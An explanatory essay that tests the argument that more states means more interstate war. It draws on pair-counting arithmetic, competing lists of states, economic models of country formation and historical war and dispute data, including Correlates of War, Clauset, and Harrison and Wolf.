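# The number of states, the number of pairs and the frequency of interstate war

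## Why more states might mean more wars

An interstate war needs at least two independent states, and the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of states. Harrison and Wolf (2011), in *The Frequency of Wars*, count fewer than 50 independent states in 1870 and more than 180 by the end of the twentieth century. Over the same period, the number of pairs rose from about a thousand to more than 17,000. According to the counting argument, if each pair carries some small risk of war, a world with more states should have many more wars. It is harder to say whether this argument describes the world, because that depends on which states can fight each other and on what happens to old quarrels when new states appear.

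### The terms

Most statistical work on war draws on the Correlates of War Project, which David Singer and Mel Small began and whose data start in 1816. A state here is a political unit that a dataset counts as independent in a given year. The project's *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025) uses population, diplomatic missions and membership of the League of Nations or the United Nations as its criteria.

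A pair of states is called a dyad, and one pair observed for one year is a dyad-year. France and Germany in 1913 are one dyad-year, and France and Germany in 1914 are another. The Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) describes a ready-made file with a row for every pair in every year. It also describes a "directed" file in which each pair appears twice, so that a researcher can ask separately whether A attacked B and whether B attacked A. Dyad-years appeal to researchers partly because they provide a larger sample. Yearly totals of war provide about 200 observations, as the online chapter *Dyadic Models of Conflict* points out, while the directed file for the same period has 1,836,630.

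The usual definition of interstate war, given in Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War*, is sustained combat between the regular armed forces of states, with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths among all the states involved. A state counts as a participant if it suffers 100 deaths or sends 1,000 armed personnel into active combat. A massacre of disarmed prisoners is not a war under this definition, because only one side is fighting. The threshold of 1,000 deaths is a convention, and other projects use different ones. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) recognises an armed conflict from 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year.

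A militarized dispute is a much wider category than a war. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers cases from 1816 to 2014 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. Coders grade each dispute on a five-step scale: no military action, threat, display of force, use of force, war. "Use of force" covers a wide range of events. Gleditsch and Pickering (2014), in *Wars are becoming less frequent*, found that it includes Canada's seizure of four American fishing boats in May 1997, after talks on salmon quotas broke down; the captains paid a fine and went home. In a reply with the same title as their 2012 paper, *The Frequency of Wars*, Harrison and Wolf answer that the German occupation of Czechoslovakia is in the same category.

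An onset is the start of a war or dispute. The Iran–Iraq War ran from 1980 to 1988, so it counts as nine dyad-years of war but only one onset. Anyone counting onsets has to decide how long a lull must last before renewed fighting counts as a new one, and UCDP offers gaps ranging from one year to twenty.

### From states to pairs

Three states, A, B and C, make three pairs: AB, AC and BC. A fourth state can pair with each of the first three, which raises the total to six, and a fifth adds four more. In general, each of n states has n − 1 possible opponents. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, once for each state in it, so the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2.

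Now suppose that every pair has the same probability p of going to war in a given year. The expected number of wars in a year is p times the number of pairs:

expected wars = p · n(n − 1)/2

The chance that the world sees at least one war takes one more step. A given pair stays at peace with probability 1 − p. If pairs are independent of one another, all of them stay at peace with probability (1 − p)^m, where m is the number of pairs. So

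chance of at least one war = 1 − (1 − p)^m

The table applies both formulas to systems of four sizes. Five is about the size of a group of great powers, and the other three are roughly the numbers of states in 1816, the mid-twentieth century and recent years. The value of p, one in ten thousand, is only for illustration.

| Actors | Pairs | Expected wars a year | Chance of at least one war in a year |
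|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 23 | 253 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 75 | 2,775 | 0.28 | 24% |
| 192 | 18,336 | 1.83 | 84% |

When the number of states rises from 23 to 192, about eightfold, the number of pairs rises about seventy-twofold. In the last two columns, expected wars rise in proportion to the number of pairs, but the chance of at least one war cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it is little use for comparing large systems. At this p, war would be nearly certain every year in a world of 400 states or of 800, but the world of 800 would be expected to have about four times as many wars.

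If the number of wars grows as n^b, where n is the number of states, then doubling the number of states multiplies the number of wars by 2^b. The counting argument implies that b, the scaling exponent, is about 2, so twice as many states would have about four times as many wars. (The growth is slightly steeper in very small systems, where going from five states to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.) To compare this prediction with history, a researcher can estimate b by plotting the logarithm of the number of wars against the logarithm of the number of states and measuring the slope.

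If the exponent b is 1, the number of wars grows in proportion to the number of states. The average state then fights as often as before, and the rate of war per pair roughly halves each time the number of states doubles. If b is 0, the number of wars stays the same however many states there are. Going from 23 states to 192 multiplies the number of wars by about seventy if b is 2 and by about eight if b is 1.

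### A newcomer among 187 countries

Harrison and Wolf's reply gives an example from 1992 to 2001, when the world had on average 187 countries, of which 92 were not democracies. Each year an average of 38 pairs were in a dispute that reached at least a display of force, and every one of those pairs included a non-democracy. Harrison and Wolf treat the risk of such a dispute between two democracies as roughly zero and conclude that any other pair had an annual risk of 0.3 per cent.

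The denominator is missing, but it is easy to calculate. The 187 countries make 17,391 pairs, of which 4,465 are between two of the 95 democracies. The remaining 12,926 pairs include at least one non-democracy. Thirty-eight divided by 12,926 is 0.29 per cent.

In this calculation, a new country that is not a democracy forms 187 new pairs, each with a 0.3 per cent risk of a dispute in a given year. The chance that the country has at least one dispute in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.003)^187, or 43 per cent, and over a decade it is 99.6 per cent. A new democracy is at risk of disputes only with the 92 non-democracies, so its chance is 24 per cent in one year and 94 per cent in ten.

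The risk of 0.3 per cent is an average over pairs as different as India and Pakistan and two countries with hardly any dealings. Multiplying it by 187 gives about 0.55 disputes a year, which is simply the record of a typical existing non-democracy. The calculation therefore assumes that a newcomer will be an average member of its class, and does not show that it will be in trouble. Palau, an island state with a population that Gleditsch and Pickering put at barely 20,000, joined the list of states in December 1994. As a new democracy it would get the same 24 per cent as a country with a contested land border and a large army. Some newcomers, however, will be well above the average. Harrison and Wolf say that they set aside the fact that new states often emerge from conflict, which might raise their risk in the early years.

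The 43 per cent is also a chance of a dispute, and most disputes fall well short of war. Of the 2,229 disputes in the data that reached at least a display of force, 107 were wars, or just under 5 per cent. Applying that share to the newcomer gives roughly a 3 per cent chance of war in a year. This conversion is crude, but it is a better guide than 43 per cent to the order of magnitude. The figure could be lower because wars made up a shrinking share of disputes over the twentieth century, or higher because a big war involves many pairs at once.

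### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The counting argument assumes that every pair of states can fight, that all pairs carry the same risk, that pairs are independent, and that the risk per pair does not change as n grows. These assumptions affect the formulas in different ways, and some matter less than they seem to.

The assumption that every pair of states can fight is the easiest to doubt. Paraguay and Mongolia are landlocked and on different continents, and it is hard to see how either would get an army to the other. Such pairs add to the number of pairs without adding any wars. How much this matters depends on how the number of pairs that can fight grows with the number of states. If each state could only ever reach six others, however many existed, n states would make 3n pairs able to fight, and the scaling exponent would drop from 2 to 1 with no change in any state's willingness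 to go to war. Gleditsch and Pickering reject most of what Harrison and Wolf conclude, but they accept that the number of possible wars could depend on "interaction opportunities" and control for the number of states in their own analysis. How many of these opportunities a new state adds is still an open question.

Some pairs of states can be a thousand times as dangerous as others, but this alone matters little for the expected number of wars, which is still the average risk times the number of pairs. It matters more when new states change the average. Gleditsch and Hegre (1997), in *Peace and Democracy*, examine how the total changes when risk depends on the type of pair. They start from what they call the conventional wisdom, that democracies do not fight each other but fight about as often as other states overall. For both to hold, a mixed pair of one democracy and one non-democracy must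 be more dangerous than a pair of non-democracies. It follows that the spread of democracy first produces more war, and reduces it only later. Suppose the number of states is fixed, mixed pairs are twice as dangerous as pairs of non-democracies, and democratic pairs carry no risk. War then peaks when a third of all states are democracies, at a level a third higher than in a world without any. Harrison and Wolf's calculation, by contrast, gives mixed pairs and pairs of non-democracies the same risk, 0.3 per cent.

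The expected number of pairs at war is the same whether or not wars spread from one pair to the next, but the formula for the chance of at least one war assumes that they break out independently. A world in which two pairs go to war every year has the same average as one with forty-nine years of peace and then a single war among 100 pairs. But the second world is at peace 98 per cent of the time, far more often than the formula for the chance of at least one war predicts.

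Harrison and Wolf count 155 pairwise conflicts in the Second World War. Seven Axis countries against eighteen opponents makes 126, France's change of side adds 17, and the later defections of Italy, Bulgaria and Romania add 12. These conflicts did not begin independently of one another. Gleditsch and Pickering see no good reason to measure the frequency of war by pairs, and they note that some of the pairs in such counts never fought. Finland and the United States were on opposite sides, for example, but the United States never declared war on Finland. Harrison and Wolf concede that not every country fought every other, but they count pairs because they want to know what each new state adds. The dyadic file in the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816–2007* includes a pair only if each state lost at least 100 dead, or deployed at least 1,000 troops, in battles against the other.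 This stricter rule shows more accurately which states fought each other, but the pairs it counts are still not independent.

The same difficulty applies across years. Harrison and Wolf's ten-year figures of 99.6 and 94 per cent are calculated as if each year were independent of the others, but in their own series about half of a year's level of conflict carries over into the next. One newcomer may have disputes year after year while another has none, so the share of newcomers that go a decade without a dispute should be larger than the calculation implies.

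The argument is weakest on the risk per pair. Harrison and Wolf write the number of pairwise conflicts as the number of pairs multiplied by the rate per pair. This is true by definition in any year, so it becomes a prediction only if the rate stays constant as the number of pairs grows. Raknerud and Hegre (1997), in *The Hazard of War*, found that the growing number of countries violates this assumption, on which two influential studies of democracy and peace had relied. Their own model includes a measure of how relevant two states are to each other, so that a pair's risk can depend on the number of states in the system. Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, had argued from the same count of pairs that more actors should mean less war, because a state with more partners has less attention to give to each.

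A fall in the rate of conflict per pair can cancel almost all the effect of growth in the number of pairs. *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore 2000) models a world with a fixed population in which individuals meet at random, two at a time. People from the same country never come into conflict, while people from different countries do so with probability q, which is the same wherever they live. If this world is divided into n countries of equal size, a person meets a foreigner with probability 1 − 1/n, so total conflict is q(1 − 1/n). This rises with the number of countries but soon levels off, reaching 96 per cent of its upper limit at 23 countries and 99 per cent at 192. That eightfold increase in countries multiplies the number of pairs by seventy-two but adds only about 4 per cent to conflict. Because the population is fixed, contact between any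 two countries falls almost as fast as the number of pairs grows.

Conflict in this model can mean anything from open war to hard bargaining over trade, and real states do not meet at random. But the model is still useful to compare with the counting argument, which assumes a constant risk for each pair of states, whereas the model assumes a constant risk for each pair of people. It is not obvious which assumption is closer to the truth when a country splits in two. Each half may acquire a full set of foreign disputes, or the halves may divide up the old ones and add a new one between themselves.

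In Alesina and Spolaore's model, the number of countries depends on the risk of conflict, which the simple formula does not allow for. Large countries are cheaper to defend per head, so when the world becomes safer, people can afford smaller ones, and countries break up. If the world starts with only a few large countries, the breakup can add more conflict than the safer conditions remove. For some values of the costs of government and the stakes of conflict, a fall in q from 0.92 to 0.82 raises the number of countries from two to three and total conflict from 0.46 to 0.55. A plot of conflict against the number of countries in that world would show both rising together, but it would mix the effect of the extra border with the effect of the safer conditions that made the third country possible.

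## How states are counted and why their number changes

Published counts of the states that existed in 1820 range from 23 to about 219, mostly because they use different rules for what qualifies as a state. By the lowest count, the number of pairs of states has risen about seventyfold since then, to 18,336, while by the highest it has fallen by almost a quarter, from 23,871.

### Rival lists of states

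The figure of 23 comes from the Correlates of War Project. For the years before 1920, the project counts a state only if it had a population above 500,000 and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France, each headed by at least a chargé d'affaires. From 1920, a state must either belong to the League of Nations or the United Nations, or have a population above 500,000 and missions from any two major powers.

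Singer and Small, who drew up these rules, first planned to check whether most other governments recognised a state. They found that the majority followed Britain and France, so they checked only those two. They also required a diplomatic mission in the capital, because a government might recognise a new state and then send nobody for years. This requirement had large effects in Latin America, where European powers recognised most of the new republics in the 1820s but sent few permanent missions for several decades. Argentina declared independence in 1816 but enters the list only in 1841 (Teorell 2022, *The Diplomatic Representation (DipRep) Codebook*).

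The population threshold also affects the count. Singer and Small calculated that a minimum of one million would remove twelve states, including Paraguay and Uruguay, for the whole period from 1816 to 1919. Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay from 1864 to 1870 in one of the deadliest wars in South American history. Under the higher threshold, that war would have no state on Paraguay's side and would drop out of the interstate record. After 1920, members of the League or the UN need no minimum population, so part of the later growth in the number of states comes from a looser rule.

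Singer and Small used their own judgment in some cases. India belonged to the League between the wars, but they left it out because Britain ran its foreign policy. They also left out Manchukuo, Japan's puppet state in Manchuria, although it had the required two major-power missions by 1937. They included Mongolia from 1921, when only the Soviet Union recognized it, because they judged it at least as independent as Panama or Nicaragua. A government driven from its territory stays on the list while it keeps 100,000 troops in combat. Belgium and Serbia therefore stayed on the list during the First World War, while the Netherlands and Poland were dropped during the Second.

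Gleditsch and Ward (1999), in *A revised list of independent states since the congress of Vienna*, dropped the requirement that a state host European diplomatic missions. According to Gleditsch and Pickering, their list includes units that have a relatively autonomous administration over some territory, are considered distinct by local actors or the state they depend on, and have more than 250,000 people. China, Japan and Iran, which no European power colonised, can therefore be counted as states before they received European missions. Palau is excluded because its population is below the threshold.

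Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011*, found 363 states that existed at some point in those years. The total rose to 482 when Butcher and Griffiths (2020), in *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2*, lowered the minimum population from 100,000 to 10,000 and refined their data collection. The additions include Fiji, a state from June 1871 to October 1874, and Gianyar on Bali, which appears three separate times between 1816 and 1900. Besides meeting the population minimum, a state must have autonomy over a specific population and sovereignty that is either uncontested or acknowledged by the relevant international actors.

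Small size does not explain all the gaps in the older list. *Alternative international systems?* (2015), which uses the first version of the dataset, counts 96 states missing from the Correlates of War list. Twenty of them had more than half a million people, so they presumably did not meet the list's requirement for diplomatic relations.

| List | Minimum population | Counts | Trend from 1816 to the First World War |
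|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War Project | 500,000, with none for League and UN members after 1920 | 23 in 1820, fewer than 50 in 1870 | Rises, with a dip when Italy and Germany unify |
| Gleditsch and Ward | 250,000 | Well above the Correlates of War count through the nineteenth century | Rises early with Latin American independence, then loses states to unification and conquest |
| Griffiths and Butcher, version 1 | 100,000 | 134 in 1816 | Falls to a low in 1912 |
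| Butcher and Griffiths, version 2 | 10,000 | About 219 in 1820 | Falls |

The figure of 219 appears in Butcher and Griffiths's book *Before Colonization* (2025). According to the Asian Review of Books, their count and the older one converge around the First World War, when colonisation had reached its height. Butcher and Griffiths expect most people to agree that there are between 193 and 196 states today.

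The lists therefore differ most for the period in which the data are thinnest. The documentation for peacesciencer, a software package that merges conflict data, says that the differences between the first two lists are often overstated and gives a rough guess that combining them causes no trouble in more than 90 per cent of applications. That may well be right for research on the decades since 1945. It is less reassuring for estimating a scaling exponent over two centuries, because the nineteenth century makes up half of that period and accounts for nearly all the disagreement about n.

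### How the rules move wars in and out of the record

Changing the list of states also changes the list of interstate wars. Gleditsch and Pickering give the example of the War of the Confederation, which Chile fought from 1836 to 1839 against the Peruvian-Bolivian Confederation, a union of its two northern neighbours. The Correlates of War list does not count Chile or Peru as states until the end of the fighting, or Bolivia until nine years later, so the project's interstate data omit the war. Under the rules of Gleditsch and Ward, it counts as an interstate war.

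The dates assigned to states also affect which wars count as interstate. An earlier version of the Correlates of War Project's list had Afghanistan entering on 1 January 1920, and the present version has 8 August 1919. Britain and Afghanistan signed the peace that ended their third war on that August date, so under either version Afghanistan becomes a state just too late for the war to count as interstate. In India, *Alternative international systems?* treats Nagpur and Indore as independent until 1818, so Britain's war against the Marathas in 1817 and 1818 counts as a war between states. The older list has no state in India at the time, so under that list the same campaign is an imperial war.

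A list of states that fills up gradually can produce the pattern that the counting argument predicts. Suppose the world has 100 states throughout a century and four wars a year, each between two states picked at random. If the list includes only 50 of them, both sides are listed in about a quarter of the wars. On average, one war a year is then recorded as interstate, two are between a listed and an unlisted state, and one involves no listed state. As the list grows from 50 states to 100, the number of recorded interstate wars rises from one a year to four. Doubling the number of listed states quadruples the number of recorded wars, which gives a scaling exponent of 2 even though the actual numbers of states and wars per year haven't changed.

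Real lists of states are not random samples. States with British and French missions probably had more to do with each other than with the rest of the world, so a list of half the states would include more than a quarter of the wars, and the false exponent would be smaller. But the bias does occur in practice. The project's data show interstate war increasing over the nineteenth century, and Gleditsch and Pickering attribute this largely to the project's restrictive early criteria. When they use the wider list of states, some increase remains up to German unification.

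Gleditsch (2004), in *A Revised List of Wars Between and Within Independent States, 1816-2002*, rebuilt the record of wars to match the wider list of states and found additional interstate and civil wars. Other revisions do not depend on the list of states. Stam, Reiter and Horowitz, in *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007*, checked the 95 interstate wars in the Correlates of War data against the project's own criteria. For more than 30 per cent of these wars, they would change the record of whether the war took place, who fought in it, who started it or how it ended.

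### How wars destroy and create states

Even with a perfect list, the number of states would depend partly on war. Butcher and Griffiths distinguish several ways a state can end, including colonisation, conquest, voluntary unification, dissolution and partition by outside powers. They record separately whether the end was violent, which is useful because unions often follow wars. Nine of the small German states they added to their dataset end on 18 August 1866, when eight of them signed an alliance with Prussia, a few weeks after Prussia had defeated Austria. It took a war to bring this about, whether one calls it unification or conquest.

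Accession, conquest and unification account for the fall in the number of states that Griffiths and Butcher find in the nineteenth century. The number fell steadily in South and Southeast Asia, while in Africa new states were still forming as others disappeared. *Alternative international systems?* lists 28 independent states in South Asia in 1816. At least eleven of them were gone by the end of 1818, and only a few were left in 1850.

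Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) tracks states since 1816 and finds that those lying between two rivals were especially likely to die. It also finds that violent state death almost ceased after 1945. One of the main causes of decline in the number of states therefore largely disappeared just before decolonisation added dozens of new states.

Conquest can make the argument that fewer states means fewer wars look stronger than it is. In South Asia, states fought each other heavily while they were numerous, and much less once most of them had gone. But the wars had removed the states, and the conflicts that remained were within an empire. The rebellion of 1857 took place inside British India, so it does not count as an interstate war, however many people died in it.

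The end of a great war can increase the number of states. The Correlates of War Project has Poland entering the system on 3 November 1918, shortly before the armistice, and Hungary on 16 November, shortly after it. Both became independent because the war had caused empires to collapse. Since there were fewer states during the fighting than after it, a researcher who looked only at the years around 1918 would seem to find that more states go with less war.

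New borders can also change how a war already under way is classified. Armenians and Azerbaijanis began fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh in 1988, when both were Soviet citizens. At the end of 1991 the Soviet Union broke up into fifteen states, which make 105 pairs, and one of those pairs, Armenia and Azerbaijan, was already fighting. The breakup did not cause this war, though it probably helped it to grow by leaving the two sides with Soviet weapons and no common government. Similarly, South Sudan became independent on 9 July 2011, after decades of civil war. When the Sudanese and South Sudanese armies fought over the Heglig oilfield the following spring, the conflict was between states, though it would have been a domestic one a year earlier.

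In both cases the antagonists existed before the new state did, and they were quarrelling partly over whether there should be a border between them. This differs from the counting argument, in which a new state enters the system as a stranger and quarrels with whichever states it meets. A researcher who wants to know how much extra violence a new state brings has to subtract the civil war that would otherwise have continued.

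### A model in which safety breaks countries up

In Alesina and Spolaore's model, people from different countries clash with probability q when they meet. The model also explains what determines the number of countries. In a simplified version, a population of size one is spread evenly along a line and divided into n countries of equal size. Each country has a government in the middle, which costs k to run. Since each country has a population of 1/n, the cost per person is nk, which is higher when countries are smaller.

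The drawback of large countries is that people far from the centre get laws and services that suit them less well. With n countries, the average distance to the government is 1/(4n). If each unit of distance lowers a person's welfare by a, the average loss is a/(4n).

Defence is the third cost. Suppose that a clash is over a prize worth v, and that each side gets a share equal to its share of the two countries' combined arms. Each country buys arms until the last unit only just pays for itself. When all of them do this, defence spending per head comes to (qv/4)(1 − 1/n). Nobody gains from it, because equally armed countries split every prize in half, but a country that disarmed alone would lose everything. The total is:

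cost per head = nk + a/(4n) + (qv/4)(1 − 1/n)

If borders settle where this cost is lowest, and a is larger than qv, then

n = ½ √((a − qv)/k)

The number of countries rises when q falls, because a large country's saving on defence then matters less.

Alesina and Spolaore conclude that a breakup of countries reduces the peace dividend, the money saved on arms when the world becomes safer. In the earlier example, q fell from 0.92 to 0.82 and the number of countries rose from two to three. Defence spending per head is proportional to q(1 − 1/n), so it would rise by about 19 per cent, and the breakup would more than cancel the dividend.

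The model also covers the case where one country splits in two. If two countries each hold half of the world's people, total conflict is q/2. When one of them splits into two equal parts, the two new countries together have as much conflict with the other country as the original did, so that amount stays at q/2. Conflict between the two new countries adds q/8. The number of pairs rises from one to three, but total conflict rises by only 25 per cent.

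Even that increase depends on the assumption that compatriots never fight each other. If the people of the two halves had already been clashing at the rate q before they separated, the split would not add to total violence. It would only reclassify q/8 of it from civil to interstate, much as in Nagorno-Karabakh. In the other direction, the model omits violence over the split itself, because it places borders wherever the cost per head is lowest and lets them move without a war of secession.

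### War among states outside Europe

Researchers can use the wider lists to test whether state systems outside Europe had the same rate of war. *Alternative international systems?* examines West Africa, Southeast Asia and South Asia in the nineteenth century. It combines the new list of states with other sources, including Peter Brecke's catalogue of violent conflicts since 1400, and compares rates of war because a region with more states could have more wars for that reason alone. The paper finds that wars between states were more frequent but less intense in systems of decentralised states.

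In some states, a ruler governed the centre directly and the outlying areas through vassals or local chiefs. Griffiths (2025) describes systems with fuzzy borders, graded power and overlapping sovereignty, and traces these features partly to the difficulty of moving people, goods and ideas in the nineteenth century. Two such systems with the same number of states as Europe would have the same number of pairs but not the same number of wars. A calculation that assigns every pair the same risk of war would have trouble explaining this difference, whatever the correct number of states.

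The finding on frequency is more secure than the one on intensity because, as the article acknowledges, reliable figures for the severity of these wars are often missing. But the frequency finding also depends on how wars are classified. Where a vassal only partly belongs to a kingdom, the same campaign can be counted as a war between two states or as the suppression of a revolt, so a list that treats more vassals as independent will include more interstate wars. The article leaves out states that intervened in other states' civil wars, partly because it was hard to tell from Brecke's catalogue which kind of war they were fighting.

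### Reading a correlation between n and war

Suppose a researcher plots the number of wars against the number of states on logarithmic scales and finds a slope of 1. That slope measures the effect of extra states on war only if neither war nor its other causes affect the number of states. Conquest makes the slope steeper when it reduces both the number of states and the amount of fighting. A new border that turns a civil war into an interstate war also makes it steeper. New states formed in the peace after a great war make it flatter. An estimate near 1 could therefore come from a true exponent of 2 or 0, depending on which of these processes dominated the period.

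Using the previous year's number of states as the explanatory variable would help a little, since this year's war cannot change last year's count. It would not help much with causes that act over several years. Tension between Moscow and the West had been easing for several years before the Soviet Union broke up, and in Alesina and Spolaore's model, too, tension eases before states break up. The fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh had also begun more than three years before the breakup.

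A more promising comparison would follow pairs that existed throughout, such as Britain and France or Sweden and Denmark, to see whether they fought more or less often as other states joined the system. This would test the assumption that the risk of war per pair stays constant as n grows. Counting a new state cannot by itself add a war between two existing ones, so any change in how often a pair fought would have to come from a change in its risk. But a sample of pairs that lasted two centuries would leave out those in which one state conquered the other early on.

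## How often wars happened as the number of states grew

On the Correlates of War list, the number of states rose from 23 in 1816 to 192 in 2003, and the number of pairs grew about 72-fold. Interstate wars still broke out at about the same rate throughout, roughly one every two years. Recorded disputes became more frequent, but researchers disagree about how much of that increase is real.

### A steady rate of war

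Using data for 1820 to 1945, the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson argued that wars break out at random, at a constant average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance of a new war is then the same every year, however long the world has been at peace, and the gaps between wars vary a good deal around their average. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, applied modern tests to the 95 interstate wars that the Correlates of War Project records between 1823 and 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, with gaps of up to 18 years, and Clauset found that a constant rate could plausibly have produced this pattern.

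A test on 95 wars can miss a moderate rise or fall, so this result does not prove that the rate was constant. Clauset concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. But the counting argument implies a dramatic change. The Correlates of War list has 23 states in 1816, 34 in 1870, 61 in 1920, 75 in 1950, 124 in 1965 and 192 in 2003. Joining these figures with straight lines gives roughly 700,000 dyad-years between 1823 and 2003, or one war for every 7,300 dyad-years. At that constant risk, the 253 pairs of the early nineteenth century would have produced a war about every 29 years, and the 18,336 pairs of 2003 would have produced five every two years.

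*Patterns in International Warfare, 1816-1965*, which Small and Singer published half a century before Clauset's study, found no trend in the frequency of war, although the number of states had risen from 23 to 124. The table compares both records with two simple predictions, one assuming a constant rate of war for the world as a whole and the other a constant risk for each pair of states. Large wars here are those in the top quarter of Clauset's list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

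| Record | Later part | Wars recorded in the later part | Expected at a constant world rate | Expected at a constant risk per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small and Singer: 50 interstate wars, 1816–1965 | 1920–1965 | 21 at most | 15 | 32 |
| Clauset: 24 large wars, 1823–2003 | 1940–2003 | 5 | 8 | 20 |

(Small and Singer's 21 wars since 1920 include colonial wars, so the number between states may be lower.)

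Small and Singer's record is especially useful because it stops in 1965. Nuclear weapons existed for only its last twenty years, and world trade was only just returning to its 1914 level, so neither can explain much of the shortfall. The wider lists of states would not support the prediction either, because they add early states and early wars, which makes a rise in war harder to find.

Clauset counts five large wars after 1939, fewer than even a constant world rate would suggest. To test whether this long peace needs a special explanation, he kept the historical dates on which wars began and drew their sizes at random from the whole record. In 62 per cent of these simulated histories, there was a period at least as long as the real peace with no more large wars than it had. He estimates that the postwar pattern would have to continue for another century before it could be statistically distinguished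 from chance. The test is therefore too weak to distinguish a constant rate of large wars from a slowly falling one, but four times as many large wars would have been easy to detect.

The years from 2004 to 2010, when Gleditsch and Pickering's data show no interstate war, support the same conclusion. At an average of one new war every 1.91 years, a given gap between wars has about a 2.6 per cent chance of lasting at least seven years, so two or three such gaps would be expected in a series of 95 wars. At an average of five new wars every two years, the chance that a given gap lasts that long is about one in forty million.

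All these records begin after the Napoleonic Wars. If they began in the 1790s, they would open with two decades in which nearly every state in Europe was fighting, and a rising trend would be even harder to find. The records also leave out most fighting within states. Small and Singer count 43 wars that states fought against colonies and other opponents outside the system. These wars became rarer as empires gave way to independent countries, but interstate wars did not increase to replace them. Some of the violence may have shifted to civil wars, which Small and Singer did not count.

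### Wars per pair

If the number of wars stays level while the number of pairs grows, the rate per pair falls. Jackson and Nei (2015), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, calculate that each pair of countries averaged 0.00056 wars a year from 1820 to 1959 and 0.00005 from 1960 to 2000, less than a tenth as many. The choice of dividing year makes little difference. The rate falls from 0.00059 to 0.00006 with a break at 1950, and from 0.00053 to 0.00005 with a break at 1970. Wars per country fell less, from 0.012 a year before 1960 to 0.004 afterwards.

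In the graph accompanying these figures, Jackson and Nei count one entry for each participant in a war, so a war with twenty belligerents counts ten times as much as a war between two, and the world wars count very heavily. The averages in their text seem to be based on the number of wars instead. They mention 27 wars since 1950, about one every two years. Divided by an average of about 10,000 pairs, that is 0.00005 wars per pair per year, close to their figure. Counting participants would at least double the result, since every war has at least two.

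The number of wars in the world can be estimated from these rates. The rate per country equals the rate per pair multiplied by (n − 1)/2. Jackson and Nei's figures therefore imply an average of about 44 countries in the earlier period and about 160 in the later one. Multiplying the number of countries by the rate per country gives 0.53 wars a year before 1960 and 0.64 after. The rates are heavily rounded, so the difference between these totals means little. The number of wars may not have fallen at all, even though the rate per pair fell elevenfold.

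Clauset warns that dividing by the number of pairs produces an apparent decline even when the world's rate of war is constant. At one war every 1.91 years, the rate per pair would have fallen from about 0.002 a year in 1816 to 0.00003 in 2003 without any state becoming more peaceful. Like the counting argument, this method also assumes that pairs are independent and equally likely to go to war, and Clauset cites considerable evidence against both assumptions. Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist interviewed in Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, points out that there are more countries than there used to be and that many are irrelevant to one another.

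The rate per pair is still useful because it measures how likely two countries picked at random are to be at war. That likelihood was much lower in 1990 than in 1900, but the rate doesn't show why. Countries like France and Germany may have lost their reasons to fight, or the world may have gained thousands of pairs with no means of fighting each other.

Jackson and Nei find that militarized disputes per pair of countries fell less than wars did, from 0.006 a year before 1960 to 0.003 after. With 44 countries in the first period and 160 in the second, the total rose from about 6 disputes a year to 38. The number of countries rose less than fourfold and the number of disputes more than sixfold, so the scaling exponent b is about 1.5. The same calculation for wars gives 0.14, which is close enough to zero given the rounding. The counting argument predicts about 2 for both.

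### The rise in disputes

Harrison and Wolf base their case on the number of pairs of countries in a dispute each year, leaving out disputes that went no further than a threat. This number rose by 2 per cent a year from 1870 to 2001. It averaged 7.8 before the First World War, 18.9 from 1914 to 1945, 38.3 during the Cold War and 45.8 in the 1990s. In a footnote, they reduce the underlying trend to about 1 per cent after allowing for the persistence of conflict from one year to the next, but this understates the trend. Their equation adds about 0.94 per cent each year and carries over 0.534 of the previous year's level, so long-run growth is 0.94/(1 − 0.534), or about 2 per cent.

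Growth of 2 per cent a year for 131 years multiplies the number of disputes by about thirteen. Harrison and Wolf count a roughly seventeenfold rise in the number of pairs over the same period. If only the first and last years are compared, the counting argument fits the growth in disputes fairly well.

The years in between fit the counting argument much less well, because it requires a constant rate of disputes per pair, and the rate was only similar at the beginning and end of the period. Until about 1950, the rate fluctuated widely and tended to rise, while the number of countries changed little compared with later. Over the next fifty years, the rate fell back to its 1870s level or below, and the number of countries rose sharply. Harrison and Wolf acknowledge that quite different forces drove the increase in disputes in different periods.

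Harrison and Wolf attribute the increase to the formation of states. A new state gains the right to choose between peace and war, including war with its former compatriots. Some new states, like Serbia and Georgia, soon went to war, and others, like Kosovo, were created through war. Many colonies became independent with divided populations, and with economies that the imperial power had built for its own purposes, which made boundary conflicts more likely. Harrison and Wolf quote the political scientist Jeffrey Herbst, who argued in 1990 that African leaders had significant incentives to start wars in order to build their states.

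Harrison and Wolf also think that states have become more capable of fighting. No ruler in the sixteenth century could raise more than about 5 per cent of national income in central revenue, whereas Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union reached 60 to 70 per cent in the Second World War. Weapons have also become cheaper relative to the destruction they cause. Gleditsch and Pickering object that weapons become cheaper for both sides, and that a country's willingness to fight should depend on its chances of winning. Harrison and Wolf reply that the cost of war matters relative to the cost of trade, so two countries with different trade costs could react differently to the same fall in the price of arms.

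No small group of new states stands out as the source of the extra disputes. Russia and the Soviet Union started the most disputes, with 219, followed by the United States with 161, China with 151 and Britain with 119. Countries in the bottom half of the world by economic output started about a quarter of disputes, and that share has no trend. Leaving out every dispute that involved the United States barely changes the growth rate. A better test of whether new states brought the increase would be to leave out those formed since 1945 and see whether disputes among the older states also became more frequent.

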